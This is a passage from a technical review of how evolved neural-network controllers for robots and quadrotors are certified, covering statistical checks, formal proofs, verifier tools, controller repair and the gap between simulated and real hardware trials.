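The loop is not guaranteed to end, because no algorithm can always decide whether a general nonlinear plant has a controller that satisfies every constraint. Curcio and colleagues therefore limit the computation, and a run that reaches the limit returns no controller.

With ε and δ at 1%, the sampling bound requires 459 clean trials. Curcio and colleagues report that their networks had to pass well over 1,000 in a row. They do not state the rule that decides when the check stops, but refer to a theorem in *Simulation-Based Design of Industry-Size Control Systems with Formal Quality Guarantees* (Esposito, Leva and colleagues, 2025). That paper used the same alternation of search and checking to design a control system, with a simulated plant of 1,276 equations, and found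 certified designs within a few hours on an ordinary workstation. *Methods and tools for design and verification of Intelligent Systems*, the doctoral thesis of Picchiami, a co-author of that paper, also combines search with statistical checking to design drug treatments for a simulated patient.

Whatever the rule is, the extra trials make the evidence stronger than the stated certificate. A thousand trials without a failure support an upper limit of 0.46% on the failure probability at 99% confidence.

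### Certified results

Curcio and colleagues tested SMC-ES on walking robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The table compares the rewards they certified with the best average rewards that reinforcement learning papers reported for the same robots. The last column gives the certified rewards when the robots also had to obey a strict speed limit.

| Robot | Certified minimum, SMC-ES | Best reported average, reinforcement learning | Certified minimum with speed limit, SMC-ES |
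|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,240 | 11,888 | 6,288 |
| Ant (four legs) | 6,505 | 10,133 | 3,016 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 6,482 | 7,397 | 3,099 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,763 | 4,104 | 1,574 |

SMC-ES ranks first on the humanoid, third on Walker2d and Hopper, and fifth on Ant. These rankings put it at a disadvantage because they compare its certified minimum reward with the other methods' averages, and a minimum is a stricter measure. A controller with a minimum of 6,505 could have a much higher average, so the gap on Ant may be smaller than it looks. SMC-ES also certified the maximum reward of 1,000 on MuJoCo's version of the cart-pole.

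None of the six speed-limited robots (the four in the table, a two-legged runner and a swimmer) violated a constraint in its final check. Curcio and colleagues compared these results with published ones for eight reinforcement learning algorithms designed to respect constraints. Of the 48 averages for those algorithms, one per algorithm on each robot, 46 include some violations. The other two came with slightly higher rewards than SMC-ES had certified. The algorithms aim to keep violations below a threshold rather than at zero, so not all 46 are failures by that standard. On the swimmer, SMC-ES had fewer violations and a higher reward than any of the eight.

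"Zero violations" here means zero in the sample. Curcio and colleagues write that their humanoid "never falls regardless of its initial state", but their certificate allows a fall in up to 1% of scenarios.

The scenarios are also narrow. Without added noise, they differ only in the starting state, and MuJoCo's default starting states are small random variations on a single pose. A humanoid trial lasts at most about 15 seconds. If a robot faced an independent 1% risk of falling in every 15 seconds of an hour's walk, it would have a 91% chance of falling at least once. The real risk over an hour could be higher or lower, because the certificate does not cover 15-second periods that begin with the robot in mid-stride.

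### The test of ready-made controllers

Many researchers download and use the 25 controllers from the public library, but only six passed the same check. Those six were four of the seven for Hopper, one of the seven for Ant and one of the seven for Walker2d. None of the four humanoid controllers passed. The test was easier for these controllers than for the evolved ones, because they did not have to reach a minimum reward.

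A failed check does not show that a controller's failure rate is above 1%. A single failure is enough to fail the check, so a controller that fails in only 0.3% of scenarios would still fail a 1,000-trial check about 95% of the time. The 19 may therefore include both quite reliable controllers and ones that fall constantly. Counting failures over a fixed number of trials would have distinguished them. Even so, each of the 19 became unsafe in at least one known scenario drawn from the ordinary starting states.

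### The cost

SMC-ES took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores to produce the certified humanoid controller. Curcio and colleagues estimate that a single core would have needed 10,911 hours, or about 15 months. The reinforcement learning methods took between 5 and 20 hours on one graphics processor. The hardware differs too much for an exact ratio, but SMC-ES clearly used much more computation. The smaller robots needed less computation than the humanoid. Hopper, for example, took 7.5 hours in parallel and about 2,900 hours on one core.

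Verification is unlikely to be the main use of computation, since it takes a thousand trials and an ordinary evolutionary run takes tens of thousands. Most of the extra work probably comes from the evolution strategy, which needs many trials for each update, and from satisfying every constraint in a growing set of scenarios.

Some of the run time is also avoidable. When Curcio and colleagues increased the number of cores from 128 to 1,024 for one of the speed-limited robots, the run time fell from 4.05 hours to 1.02. Eight times as many cores made the program only about four times as fast because it sends whole networks between machines. The seed-sharing method of Salimans and colleagues would remove much of that traffic.

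### Is the comparison with reinforcement learning fair?

These experiments compare a complete process of training, checking and repair with training alone, so they do not show that evolution produces safer controllers than reinforcement learning. The evolved networks were retrained each time they failed a check, with the failed scenarios added to the training set. The ready-made controllers were checked once and not retrained on their failures. SMC-ES also treated safety as a constraint, while the ready-made controllers had only a bonus for it.

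The test of ready-made controllers includes a small comparison without the repair loop. Two of the three random-search controllers passed, compared with four of the 22 from reinforcement learning. But if the six passes had been distributed at random among the 25 controllers, at least two would have gone to random-search controllers 13% of the time. The library also had no random-search controller for the humanoid, the robot on which every controller tested failed.

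Two experiments would separate the causes. The first would run the same loop with reinforcement learning in place of the evolution strategy, giving both the same computing budget. This is feasible because *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* mentions that researchers have already used statistical model checking to improve controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The second would report how often the first network from each method passes, before any repair. The design of SMC-ES gives some reason to expect that the loop matters more than the search method inside it, because the loop exposes a network to its own failures, but this is only a guess.

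### Checking many candidates in turn

The loop creates a statistical problem of its own. Imagine that it checks K networks one after another and that each of them fails in slightly more than 1% of scenarios. Each has a chance of almost δ of passing by luck, and the loop stops at the first one that does. The chance that a bad network ends up with a certificate is then about

1 − (1 − δ)^K ≤ Kδ

With δ at 1%, this probability is 9.6% after ten checks and 50% after 69. This is another form of the winner's curse, and fresh scenarios do not prevent it because the program keeps checking networks until one passes.

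Curcio and colleagues use the same δ for every check and do not correct for the number of checks. Their proof applies the theorem to the last check as if it were the only one, so the proof as written does not establish 99% confidence for the whole procedure.

Their certificates are probably sound in practice, even though the proof has a gap. If every check requires at least 1,000 clean trials, a network that fails in more than 1% of scenarios has a probability below 0.0043% of passing. The loop could check 231 such networks and the chance that any of them passes would still be under 1%.

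Control theorists had published a remedy more than ten years earlier. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) makes each check longer than the one before, so that the risks add up to a fixed total. In a simplified form of its rule, check number k gets the share

δₖ = δ / (S·k²)

where S = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 makes all the shares add up to δ. Putting δₖ into the sampling bound gives the number of trials for each check. With ε and δ at 1%, the first check needs 508 clean trials, the tenth 966 and the hundredth 1,425. The cost grows so slowly that there is little reason to leave the correction out. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) extends the idea to a whole family of algorithms that alternate between proposing a design and checking it. The paper's guarantee covers every design that such an algorithm accepts.

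### Directed search for failures

Random trials are a slow way to find rare failures. Engineers can instead search for them directly, a method called falsification. The tester gives each trial a margin, such as the smallest distance between the machine and any of its limits, and looks for scenarios that reduce the margin until it falls below zero, which counts as a failure.

Evolution is well suited to searching for scenarios in which the controller fails. The controller stays fixed, and each candidate is a scenario described by a list of numbers, such as the starting state and the timing and strength of gusts. Scenarios are fitter the closer they bring the controller to a violation, and the algorithm mutates and recombines the fittest as it would networks.

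A made-up example illustrates the difference in speed. A quadrotor flies in gusts of strength g with a sensor delay d, both on a scale from 0 to 1 with all values equally likely, and it crashes only when g + d exceeds 1.98. The crash region is a triangle covering 0.02²/2 of the possible scenarios, or one in 5,000. A check with 459 random trials has a 91% chance of missing it. Another tester starts at g = d = 0.5 and uses 1.98 − g − d as the margin. In each round, this tester tries raising and lowering each quantity separately by 0.1, then moves to the scenario with the smallest margin. Each round raises g + d by 0.1, so the tester reaches a crash in the tenth round, after about 40 trials.

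From those 40 trials, the tester learns that a crash is possible and how to reproduce it, but not how likely it is. Because he deliberately tested where crashes were likely, one crash in 40 trials would give an estimated rate of 2.5%, 125 times the true rate. The sampling bound does not apply either, since it assumes independent random draws.

A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. It may have followed the margin into a region without failures while the failures lay elsewhere, or the margin may have had no slope to follow, as with the overflow in Feldt's aircraft brake simulator. Dang (2018), in *Semi-formal Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, recommends measuring coverage in such cases, meaning how thoroughly the tests have explored the possible inputs. Coverage helps judge the effort that went into a search, but it does not give the probability of failure.

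Lehman suggested using quality-diversity algorithms to generate test scenarios, but did not test the idea on a controller. These algorithms build an archive of varied scenarios, which could reveal several unrelated failures, whereas an ordinary search tends to converge on one. As a precedent, he cited Nguyen and colleagues, who evolved images that a neural network confidently misidentified.

The simplest way to estimate a probability from a search that favours dangerous scenarios is to correct for the bias, which requires knowing exactly how strongly the sampling favours them. For example, strong wind might occur in 10% of real scenarios but in 500 of 1,000 trials. If five of those 500 trials end in a crash and none of the others do, the estimated crash rate is 10% × 5/500, or 0.1%. Without the correction, the estimate would be 0.5%. An evolutionary search has no such simple correction, because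 each new scenario depends on the results of earlier ones.

Other methods build a statistical model of the margin as they search. *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization* (2020) uses this approach to put a lower limit on the probability that a system meets its specification, and *Part-X* (2023) combines automatic test generation with probabilistic guarantees. Such methods can need far fewer simulations than random sampling when the margin changes smoothly from one scenario to the next. Where the margin jumps, as it did in Feldt's simulator, the model's predictions for untested scenarios can be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is low.

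For most evolved controllers, it is sensible to search for failures first and sample at random afterwards. *Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for Finding Requirements Violations* (2019) similarly distinguishes testing, which helps engineers find faults early in development, from statistical model checking, which belongs in the final validation. Failures that the search finds can go into the training set, as counterexamples do in SMC-ES, but they should stay out of the final sample because its value depends on random selection.

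An engineer may need both even when the final check goes well. The quadrotor in the example has a true failure rate of 0.02%, so a certificate that it fails in at most 1% of scenarios would be correct. But anyone who knew that a strong gust combined with a slow sensor would bring it down would still want to fix it before flying it over people.

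## Mathematical proofs about the controller and its plant

A mathematical proof covers every state in a stated region, including rare ones that random trials can miss, such as an unusual combination of gust and sensor delay.

Unlike a statistical certificate, a proof requires the network's weights and the plant's equations, and its conclusion is about those equations. If they leave out the lag of a rotor, the proof is still valid mathematics but may not apply to the machine. Engineers can allow for some error by proving the claim for every disturbance up to a stated size, but then they have to show by measurement that real disturbances stay below it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a small neural network, trained to imitate a quadrotor, replaces the quadrotor's equations. This simplifies the calculation,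 but a proof then covers the imitation and guarantees nothing about the quadrotor unless someone also bounds the difference between the two.

### Reachable sets, Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

Reachability analysis begins with a set of starting states and calculates a set that contains every state the plant could be in one step later. It then repeats the calculation from the new set. If none of the sets touches an unsafe state, the plant is safe for that many steps. Exact sets are usually impossible to compute, so tools compute larger ones that are certain to contain them. The excess can grow rapidly. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) notes that the method usually covers only a limited time. However, if a new set lies entirely inside the previous one, the plant can never leave the previous set, so the safety result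 holds for all later steps.

A Lyapunov function V resembles the energy of a pendulum with friction. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step:

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x)

where x′ is the next state and κ is a number between 0 and 1. If this holds wherever V is below some level ρ, and the next state always stays within the area that the proof covers, then a plant that starts below ρ remains below it and converges to the target. Control engineers call the set of all starting states that lead to the target the region of attraction, and a Lyapunov proof identifies part of it. Convergence alone is not safety, since a quadrotor might tilt by 80 degrees on its way back to level flight. The region where V is below ρ therefore has to lie within the safety constraints. It is then a safe operating region, which engineers can also use to decide when a backup controller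 should take over.

A barrier function B separates safe states from unsafe ones. It is zero or negative at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and satisfies

∇B(x) · f(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0

where f(x) is the rate at which the state changes. To become unsafe, the machine would have to cross the boundary B = 0, but at every point on that boundary it is moving back inwards. The guarantee has no time limit, and the machine does not have to settle anywhere, which suits a rover that must keep away from a wall. If a model moves in discrete steps, the state could jump over the boundary, so the proof has to cover the whole region inside it.

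### Why verifiers track dependencies

Consider a plant with one state variable that moves 20% further from zero at every step unless the controller acts:

x′ = 1.2x + u

The controller is a network of two ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise.

u = −0.8 ReLU(x) + 0.8 ReLU(−x)

Only one neuron is active at a time, and the output is always −0.8x. The next state is therefore 0.4x, so the interval [−1, 1] maps to [−0.4, 0.4]. Since the new interval lies inside the old one, a plant that starts in [−1, 1] never leaves it. The plant also converges to zero, because the function V = x² falls to 16% of its value at each step.

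The simplest automatic method, interval arithmetic, computes the range of each term and adds the ranges. The term 1.2x lies in [−1.2, 1.2] and u lies in [−0.8, 0.8], so the sum lies in [−2, 2]. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because the upper limit of 2 combines x = 1 in the first term with x = −1 in the second, although both terms contain the same x. The interval doubles at each step, so after ten steps it extends to 1,024 in each direction, while the true state has shrunk to about 0.0001 or less.

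Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how the verifier α,β-CROWN reduces this problem. It encloses each neuron between two straight lines. For an input z between −1 and 1, they are

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.5

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Substituting these lines for both neurons gives

(0.8 − 0.8α)x − 0.4 ≤ x′ ≤ (0.8 − 0.8α)x + 0.4

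The x from the plant and the x from the network are now in one expression, so they can cancel. The bounds are exactly [−0.4, 0.4] with α = 1, but with α = 0 they are [−1.2, 1.2], which is still too loose to prove anything. The verifier therefore adjusts α to find the tightest bounds.

If the bounds remain too loose, the verifier divides the region and recomputes them on each piece. In this example, even interval arithmetic succeeds after dividing [−1, 1] into four equal pieces, which together give [−0.8, 0.8]. But four pieces per state variable make 16 pieces for two variables and nearly 17 million for twelve. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, point out that a machine visits only a tiny part of such a space, and propose checking just the region ahead of the machine while it runs.

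Whether a proof succeeds can also depend on how a formula is written. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) needed to show that an expression is never positive. Interval arithmetic gave [−5.75, 1.5] for one form of the expression, which doesn't rule out positive values, and [−5, 0] for an algebraically identical form, which proves the claim.

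A verifier can end with a proof, a counterexample or neither. If it runs out of time, the controller may still be safe, because the verifier's bounds may have been too loose.

### What current tools have proved

In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained controllers together with neural Lyapunov functions and checked the results with α,β-CROWN.

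| Plant | State variables | Result | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test systems, such as a pendulum | 2 | Reaches a small region around the target and stays there | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Reaches a small region around the target and stays there | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | Never leaves a stated region | 58 hours |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | No proof, but over a million sampled flights converged | none |

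An older solver, dReal, needed between two minutes and eleven hours for the two-variable systems and returned no answer for the cart-pole. The new tool is a large improvement, but its run times still rise steeply with the number of state variables. For the 12-variable quadrotor, a longer search often found states at which the Lyapunov condition failed. These failures show a fault in the proposed Lyapunov function, but not necessarily in the controller.

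The same experiments show that a proof can depend on training the networks for it. After the first stage of training, every cart-pole controller converged in sampled trials, but none passed formal verification. In the second stage, Li and colleagues searched for states that violated the Lyapunov condition and trained both networks on them, after which all the controllers passed.

Other tools handle more variables by proving different properties. Harapanahalli and colleagues trained a controller for a ten-variable quadrotor in under ten minutes and proved that any two flights draw closer together while they remain in a stated region. They did not prove that the flights remain there. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) computes reachable sets for systems with up to 72 dimensions. These sets cover a limited time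 ahead of the machine's present state, and the planner recalculates them as the machine moves.

The networks in this field are often small. For example, the controller for a six-variable quadrotor in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) has two hidden layers of 32 tanh units and 1,379 parameters in total.

### Proofs for evolved controllers

A verifier works on a network's finished weights, so a proof is as valid for an evolved network as for any other. Published proofs for evolved networks appear to be rare, but Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues produced one in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018). They used CMA-ES to set the weights of networks that steer a simulated car along a path at constant speed. Each network had one hidden layer of 10 to 1,000 neurons, and its inputs were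 the car's distance from the path and its heading error.

To find a barrier function, the researchers simulated the car from random starting states and fitted a quadratic function that decreased along every run. They then used dReal to search for any state where the function did not decrease. If there was one, they simulated the car from that state and refitted the function. Once no such state remained, they chose a level of the function that enclosed all the starting states and none of the unsafe ones. This proved that a car that starts within one unit of a straight path, heading within 11 degrees of the path's direction, never strays more than five units from the path or turns at right angles to it.

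The whole procedure took between 32 and 746 seconds on average, depending on the network. Size alone did not determine the time, since the network with 1,000 neurons took 153 seconds, less than those with 300 and 500. But the plant was a very simple vehicle model, with two state variables, no skidding and no wind. Zhao and colleagues later proved a similar result for the same kind of car with a five-neuron controller, which they trained together with its barrier function using gradients.

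Some features of evolved networks make verification easier, and others make it harder. NEAT often produces very small networks, such as the rover controller with 50 weights, and fewer neurons leave fewer places for the verifier's bounds to loosen. α,β-CROWN can in principle handle NEAT's irregular wiring, because it accepts any network without loops that uses functions it supports, including ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and sine. Graphics processors work fastest on regular layers, but this hardly matters with 50 weights. A cart-pole controller that can only push fully left or fully right is harder to verify, because its output jumps and the proof by Tuncali and colleagues requires a continuous output. An engineer would have to treat the two pushes as separate cases.

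Recurrent links make proofs harder because the next state then depends on the network's memory as well as the plant. Each stored value becomes another state variable, so a cart-pole controller with eight recurrent units gives a closed loop with twelve variables instead of four. The single recurrent unit that NEAT found for the two-pole task would add only one.

A Lyapunov proof of exact convergence also requires the controller to output the command that keeps the plant at rest at the target, and evolution rarely produces exactly that command. If the network in the worked example output −0.8x + 0.01, the plant would settle at about 0.017 instead of zero. Li and colleagues build their controllers so that the command at the target is always correct, and they report that two earlier methods got this command wrong, which made those methods' convergence guarantees unsound. An engineer could apply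 the same correction to an evolved network, or prove only that the plant reaches a small region around the target. Any correction has to be made before the proof, as does any rounding of the weights for a small processor.

The greatest disadvantage of evolved networks is probably that their fitness functions reward performance in trials, whereas many recent proofs concern networks trained to be verifiable. Certified training includes the verifier's bound in the training objective. Li and colleagues report in their tutorial that a planar quadrotor controller trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples alone. Evolution could use the same bound as a fitness term without needing its gradient. This could require a lot of computation, because every candidate would need bounds calculated over many regions.

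### Networks that are safe by design

An engineer can also build a constraint into the network so that it holds for any choice of weights. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* adds a final layer that checks each command against a barrier condition. The layer passes an allowed command unchanged and replaces a forbidden one with the closest allowed command from a set of candidates.

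Suppose the plant in the worked example must stay within [−1, 1]. At x = 1, a network that outputs zero would send the plant to 1.2, so the layer changes the command to −0.2 and the plant stays at 1. The layer keeps the plant within these limits even if the network's weights are random.

A barrier function fails if no command within the actuator's limits can keep the plant in the safe set. With a motor limited to 0.1 in either direction, the best command at x = 1 still sends the plant to 1.2 × 1 − 0.1 = 1.1. The largest interval in which this motor can keep the plant is [−0.5, 0.5], because 1.2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.5. The method therefore needs an accurate plant model and a barrier function that accounts for the actuator's limits, and finding that function may be the hardest part.

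Evolution could set the weights of such a network if mutation left the final layer unchanged. Every descendant would then keep the guarantee, which would answer Lehman's objection that a mutated copy of a safe controller need not be safe. But because the score would reflect the corrected commands, evolution could favour networks that constantly issue commands beyond the limit and depend on the layer to correct them. A small error in the plant model would then matter at almost every step. Subtracting points for the size of each correction would discourage this dependence.

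### Repair after a failed proof

When a proof fails, retraining the network can remove one fault and introduce another. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that changes only the commands that prevent a proof. It works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and give one fixed command in each.

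ReachECO computes reachable sets until one could lead to an unsafe state, then tries other commands in the cell concerned. If none works, the mistake came earlier, as when a car is already going too fast to stop in time, so the program moves back one step and searches again. A solver then chooses one command per cell that satisfies all the repairs found so far, and the reachability analysis resumes with the altered controller.

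One controller for a simulated car completed 1,000 random trials without a collision, but the analysis found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed the analysis. The sampled trials had almost never visited some of those cells. The possible collision may have been a real but rare failure, or it may have appeared only because the enlarged sets included states that the car could never reach.

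Another controller, for a docking task, was safe in only 76% of trials from its intended starting region. Repairing and verifying it took a little over an hour and changed fewer than one cell in 100,000. On a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers that Kresse and colleagues tried. For comparison, they retrained neural controllers for the same task with a method that rewards following the specification, and every retrained controller still had failures, even in simulation.

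An ordinary evolved tanh network does not give a fixed command in each cell, but it would if engineers rounded the sensor readings to a grid before they reached the network. ReachECO's approach could then apply to it. It would be preferable to round the readings during evolution as well, so that the scores reflect the rounding.

Evolution could also repair the network, in a loop like that of SMC-ES but using a verifier's counterexamples instead of failed scenarios. However, a mutation can change the network's commands throughout the state space, so every new network would need a complete new proof.

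*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses particle swarm optimisation to find counterexamples, alongside gradient-based search and a formal solver. In this population-based method, a group of candidate points moves towards the best ones found so far. A quick search of this kind is worth running before a 21-hour proof attempt, since a single counterexample makes the attempt pointless.

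## Trials on real machines after evolution in simulation

Proofs and statistical certificates apply to a model of the physical system. If the model is wrong, a controller that passed every check can still crash, so engineers also need trials on the real machine.

### The reality gap

Researchers call the difference between a simulator and the real machine the reality gap. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate it from the performance gap, which is the effect of that difference on one controller π:

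G(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

where J is the controller's average total reward in the simulator or on the machine. A controller can have a small performance gap even in a crude simulator, provided it doesn't depend on the details that the simulator gets wrong.

A simulator can differ from the real machine in many details. Real motors take time to respond, and their gears have some play. A battery's voltage drops under load, so a robot has less force available just when it accelerates hardest. Friction varies with speed, and some parts bend even though the simulator treats them as rigid. Manufacturers often build filters into the motor electronics, and these filters change the controller's commands. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that safety measures can also widen the gap, because engineers often add protections such as virtual walls to the real robot but not to the simulation.

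Evolution selects whatever scores well, including behaviour that works only because of a simulator's error. The error doesn't have to be a bug like the ones in Sims's swimming creatures. Take the one-variable plant from the worked example on proofs and add a number g for the strength of its motor:

x′ = 1.2x + gu

Suppose a plant follows x′ = 1.2x + gu, where g is the strength of the motor and equals 1 in the simulator. The controller u = −1.2x brings the simulated plant to zero in a single step, so it gets the best possible score. Evolution in this simulator would always select it over u = −0.8x, which leaves 40% of the error after each step. If the real motor is twice as strong as the simulated one, the first controller gives x′ = −1.2x and fails, because the plant swings from side to side and the swings grow by 20% at every step. The second gives x′ = −0.4x and still settles.

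### Robot swarms

Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, tested whether the methods that do best in simulation also do best on real robots. They used swarms of 20 e-pucks, the same small wheeled robots that Montes-Gonzalez simulated, in a walled arena of about five square metres. The swarms had five missions:

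- gather on either one of two black patches
- move to a single black patch
- carry out round trips between "food" patches and a "nest"
- gather in a three-sided shelter
- pass through a gate in the right direction

The comparison covered nine versions of neuroevolution. Two used CMA-ES, two used the closely related xNES, four used NEAT, and one was EvoStick, a basic genetic algorithm with mutation and elitism. Each version produced ten controllers for every mission, with 200,000 simulated trials per controller, for a total of 450 controllers and 90 million trials. All versions used noise and random starting positions, the field's standard precautions against the reality gap.

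Hasselmann and colleagues added two baselines. One was a random walk, in which a robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle, turns for a random time and drives on. The other was Chocolate, a program that assembles controllers from 12 hand-written modules, such as "move towards the light" and "the floor is black".

In simulation, all the evolved networks did significantly better than the random walk and about as well as Chocolate's controllers, sometimes better. On the real robots, the networks were only marginally better than the random walk, and the few differences between the nine versions disappeared. CMA-ES, xNES and NEAT had no practical advantage over EvoStick. The performance of Chocolate's controllers dropped much less, and they did significantly better than all the networks.

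The real robots tended to get stuck against the walls and each other, whereas the simulated ones slid past. Small differences in sensors and motors from robot to robot also broke up the orderly circular paths seen in simulation. Both problems were worse where robots crowded together.

Hasselmann and colleagues regard the drop as a form of overfitting, in which evolution adapts a network to features that exist only in the simulator. They argue that the simulator must be reasonably accurate because the random walk, which nobody had optimised, performed about the same in simulation and on real robots. This argument is only partly convincing, because a robot on a random walk turns away from obstacles, so its results hardly depend on friction at the walls, where the simulator was wrong. The random walk also shows that a small gap between simulated and real performance doesn't make a controller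 good, since it can perform equally poorly in both settings.

The study covers only one kind of robot, one simulator and tasks with many collisions, and it does not include reinforcement learning. A single quadrotor in open air might lose less performance when moved from simulation to reality. But the study is strong evidence that engineers should not choose between evolutionary methods on simulated scores alone.

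In *Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms* (2019), Birattari, Ligot and colleagues complained that many studies tested their controllers only in simulation. A table in Kuckling's *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* (2023) lists six neuroevolution studies, three of which used real robots.

### Two small aircraft

Two projects at Delft University of Technology show how much work a transfer can take. In *Behaviour Trees for Evolutionary Robotics*, Scheper, Tijmons and colleagues (2014) evolved a controller that had to find an open window in a room and fly the DelFly Explorer, a 20-gram flapping-wing aircraft with two small cameras, through it. The controller was a behaviour tree, a hierarchy of conditions and actions, rather than a neural network. After the researchers removed redundant parts, it had only eight nodes. The aircraft turned slightly right by default,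 hard right near a wall and moderately left when it detected the window.

The evolved tree succeeded from 88% of 250 random starting positions in simulation, compared with 82% for a hand-designed tree. Neither tree worked at first on the real aircraft. The aircraft could turn in a radius of 0.5 metres instead of the simulated 1.25 metres, its controls responded faster and less evenly, and there were draughts around the window.

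The researchers could read the tree, so they adjusted it part by part. They made it accept less certain sightings of the window, changed the distance at which it avoided walls to suit a smaller room, and widened its turns to match the simulation. This took about three flights of three minutes each. The evolved tree then succeeded in 14 of 26 flights (54%) and the hand-designed tree, which needed eight tuning flights, in 12 (46%). This difference is far too small to show that evolution produced the better controller. The more useful result is that the researchers could repair an evolved controller by hand, which would be much harder with network weights.

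In *Evolved Neuromorphic Control for High Speed Divergence-based Landings of MAVs* (2020), Hagenaars, Paredes-Vallés and colleagues evolved spiking neural networks to land a Parrot Bebop 2, a small commercial quadrotor. A neuron in a spiking network adds up its inputs until they reach a threshold, then emits a brief pulse. Each network's main input was the rate at which the camera's view of the ground expands, which equals descent speed divided by height, and its output was thrust.

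Each network made four simulated landings per generation, and the simulator varied the sensor delay, sensor noise, motor response time and other settings between landings. Even so, the first network the researchers chose, which had 20 hidden neurons, switched its thrust rapidly between nearly the highest and lowest values. This worked well in simulation, but the real motors could not respond fast enough. The real quadrotor landed in two to three seconds, compared with five to six in simulation, and hit the ground faster.

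The researchers then restricted mutation to make the thrust signal change more slowly, and evolved smaller networks. They compared these networks with simple proportional controllers, whose thrust depends directly on the error in the expansion rate, and with an ordinary neural network from an earlier evolutionary project.

| Controller | Average landing time | Average touchdown speed |
|---|---|---|
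| Spiking network, one hidden neuron | 2.9 s | 0.4 m/s |
| Spiking network, no hidden neurons | 2.2 s | 1.0 m/s |
| Slower proportional controller | 2.4 s | 1.0 m/s |
| Faster proportional controller | 1.9 s | 1.2 m/s |
| Earlier evolved network | 4.4 s | 0.5 m/s |

A touchdown at 1.0 metres per second is like a drop from five centimetres, and at 0.4 metres per second from less than one centimetre. The network with one hidden neuron therefore landed most gently, and in less time than the earlier evolved network. But the test was narrow, because the quadrotor started about four metres up and a motion-capture system controlled its horizontal position. The researchers also had to add a conventional feedback controller to turn the network's thrust output into motor commands, because the simulator left out drag and the air pushed down by the rotors.

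### Curr-ES

In August 2026, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo reported the most thorough trials of evolved networks with certificates, on the cart-pole and quadrotor. Their method, Curr-ES (curriculum evolution strategy), alternates between evolving a network and checking it in fresh random scenarios, as SMC-ES does, and adds a way to enlarge the safe operating region.

Curr-ES begins with a region in which a simple linear controller provably works, according to a linear model of the plant. The region is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension for each state variable:

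xᵀPx ≤ 1

The matrix P determines the region's shape, and the half-length of each axis is 1/√eᵢ, where eᵢ is an eigenvalue of P. Once a network has passed the statistical check on this region, the program lengthens one axis a little and evolves the network further on the larger region. If the new network passes a fresh check, the program keeps it and moves on to the next axis. If not, the program returns to the last network that passed and stops lengthening that axis. The process ends when no axis can grow. Every enlargement needs at least one more check, so the chance that a bad network passes one by luck grows with each enlargement, as it does with repeated checks in SMC-ES.

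The final region was 6.14 times as large as the provable one for the cart-pole and 224.04 times as large for the quadrotor. If these figures compare volumes, which the method tries to maximise, the average axis grew by about 57% in both cases, and the quadrotor's figure is larger because it has 12 state variables to the cart-pole's four (1.57⁴ ≈ 6.1 and 1.57¹² ≈ 224).

The number of dimensions also affects the certificate, which allows failures from up to 1% of starting states drawn evenly from the region. In 12 dimensions, only about 1% of an ellipsoid's volume lies within 68% of the distance from its center to its edge. The random trials therefore provide little direct evidence about flights that start near the target. Flights from the edge must pass through the middle to reach the target, which reduces this concern, but an engineer whose quadrotor usually starts close to a hover should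 still test those states separately.

For comparison, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo used the three soft actor-critic controllers from their test of safety terms and a fourth that learned a correction to the linear controller. All four trained in varied simulators. The table gives the share of scenarios with a violation, now also for the enlarged region.

| Controller | Cart-pole, original region | Cart-pole, enlarged region | Quadrotor, original region | Quadrotor, enlarged region |
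|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curr-ES, with or without noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain soft actor-critic | 13.66% | 20.20% | 8.58% | 18.69% |
| With stability reward | 2.57% | 7.20% | 5.26% | 14.95% |
| With adaptive multiplier | 2.55% | 7.06% | 47.62% | 54.05% |
| Correcting the linear controller | 4.97% | 8.35% | 14.60% | 40.65% |

The differences are large, but one method again combines training with checking and repair in a loop, while the other uses training alone. The methods also used very different amounts of computation. Curr-ES without noise took 2.46 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores for the cart-pole and 14.33 hours for the quadrotor, while each reinforcement learning controller trained for a million steps, which took about 4 or 10 hours on one faster core.

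On hardware, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo tested only the controllers that had passed a check, which were the two evolved networks and the linear controller. They tested none trained by reinforcement learning, so the real-world results can't show whether evolution or reinforcement learning transfers better.

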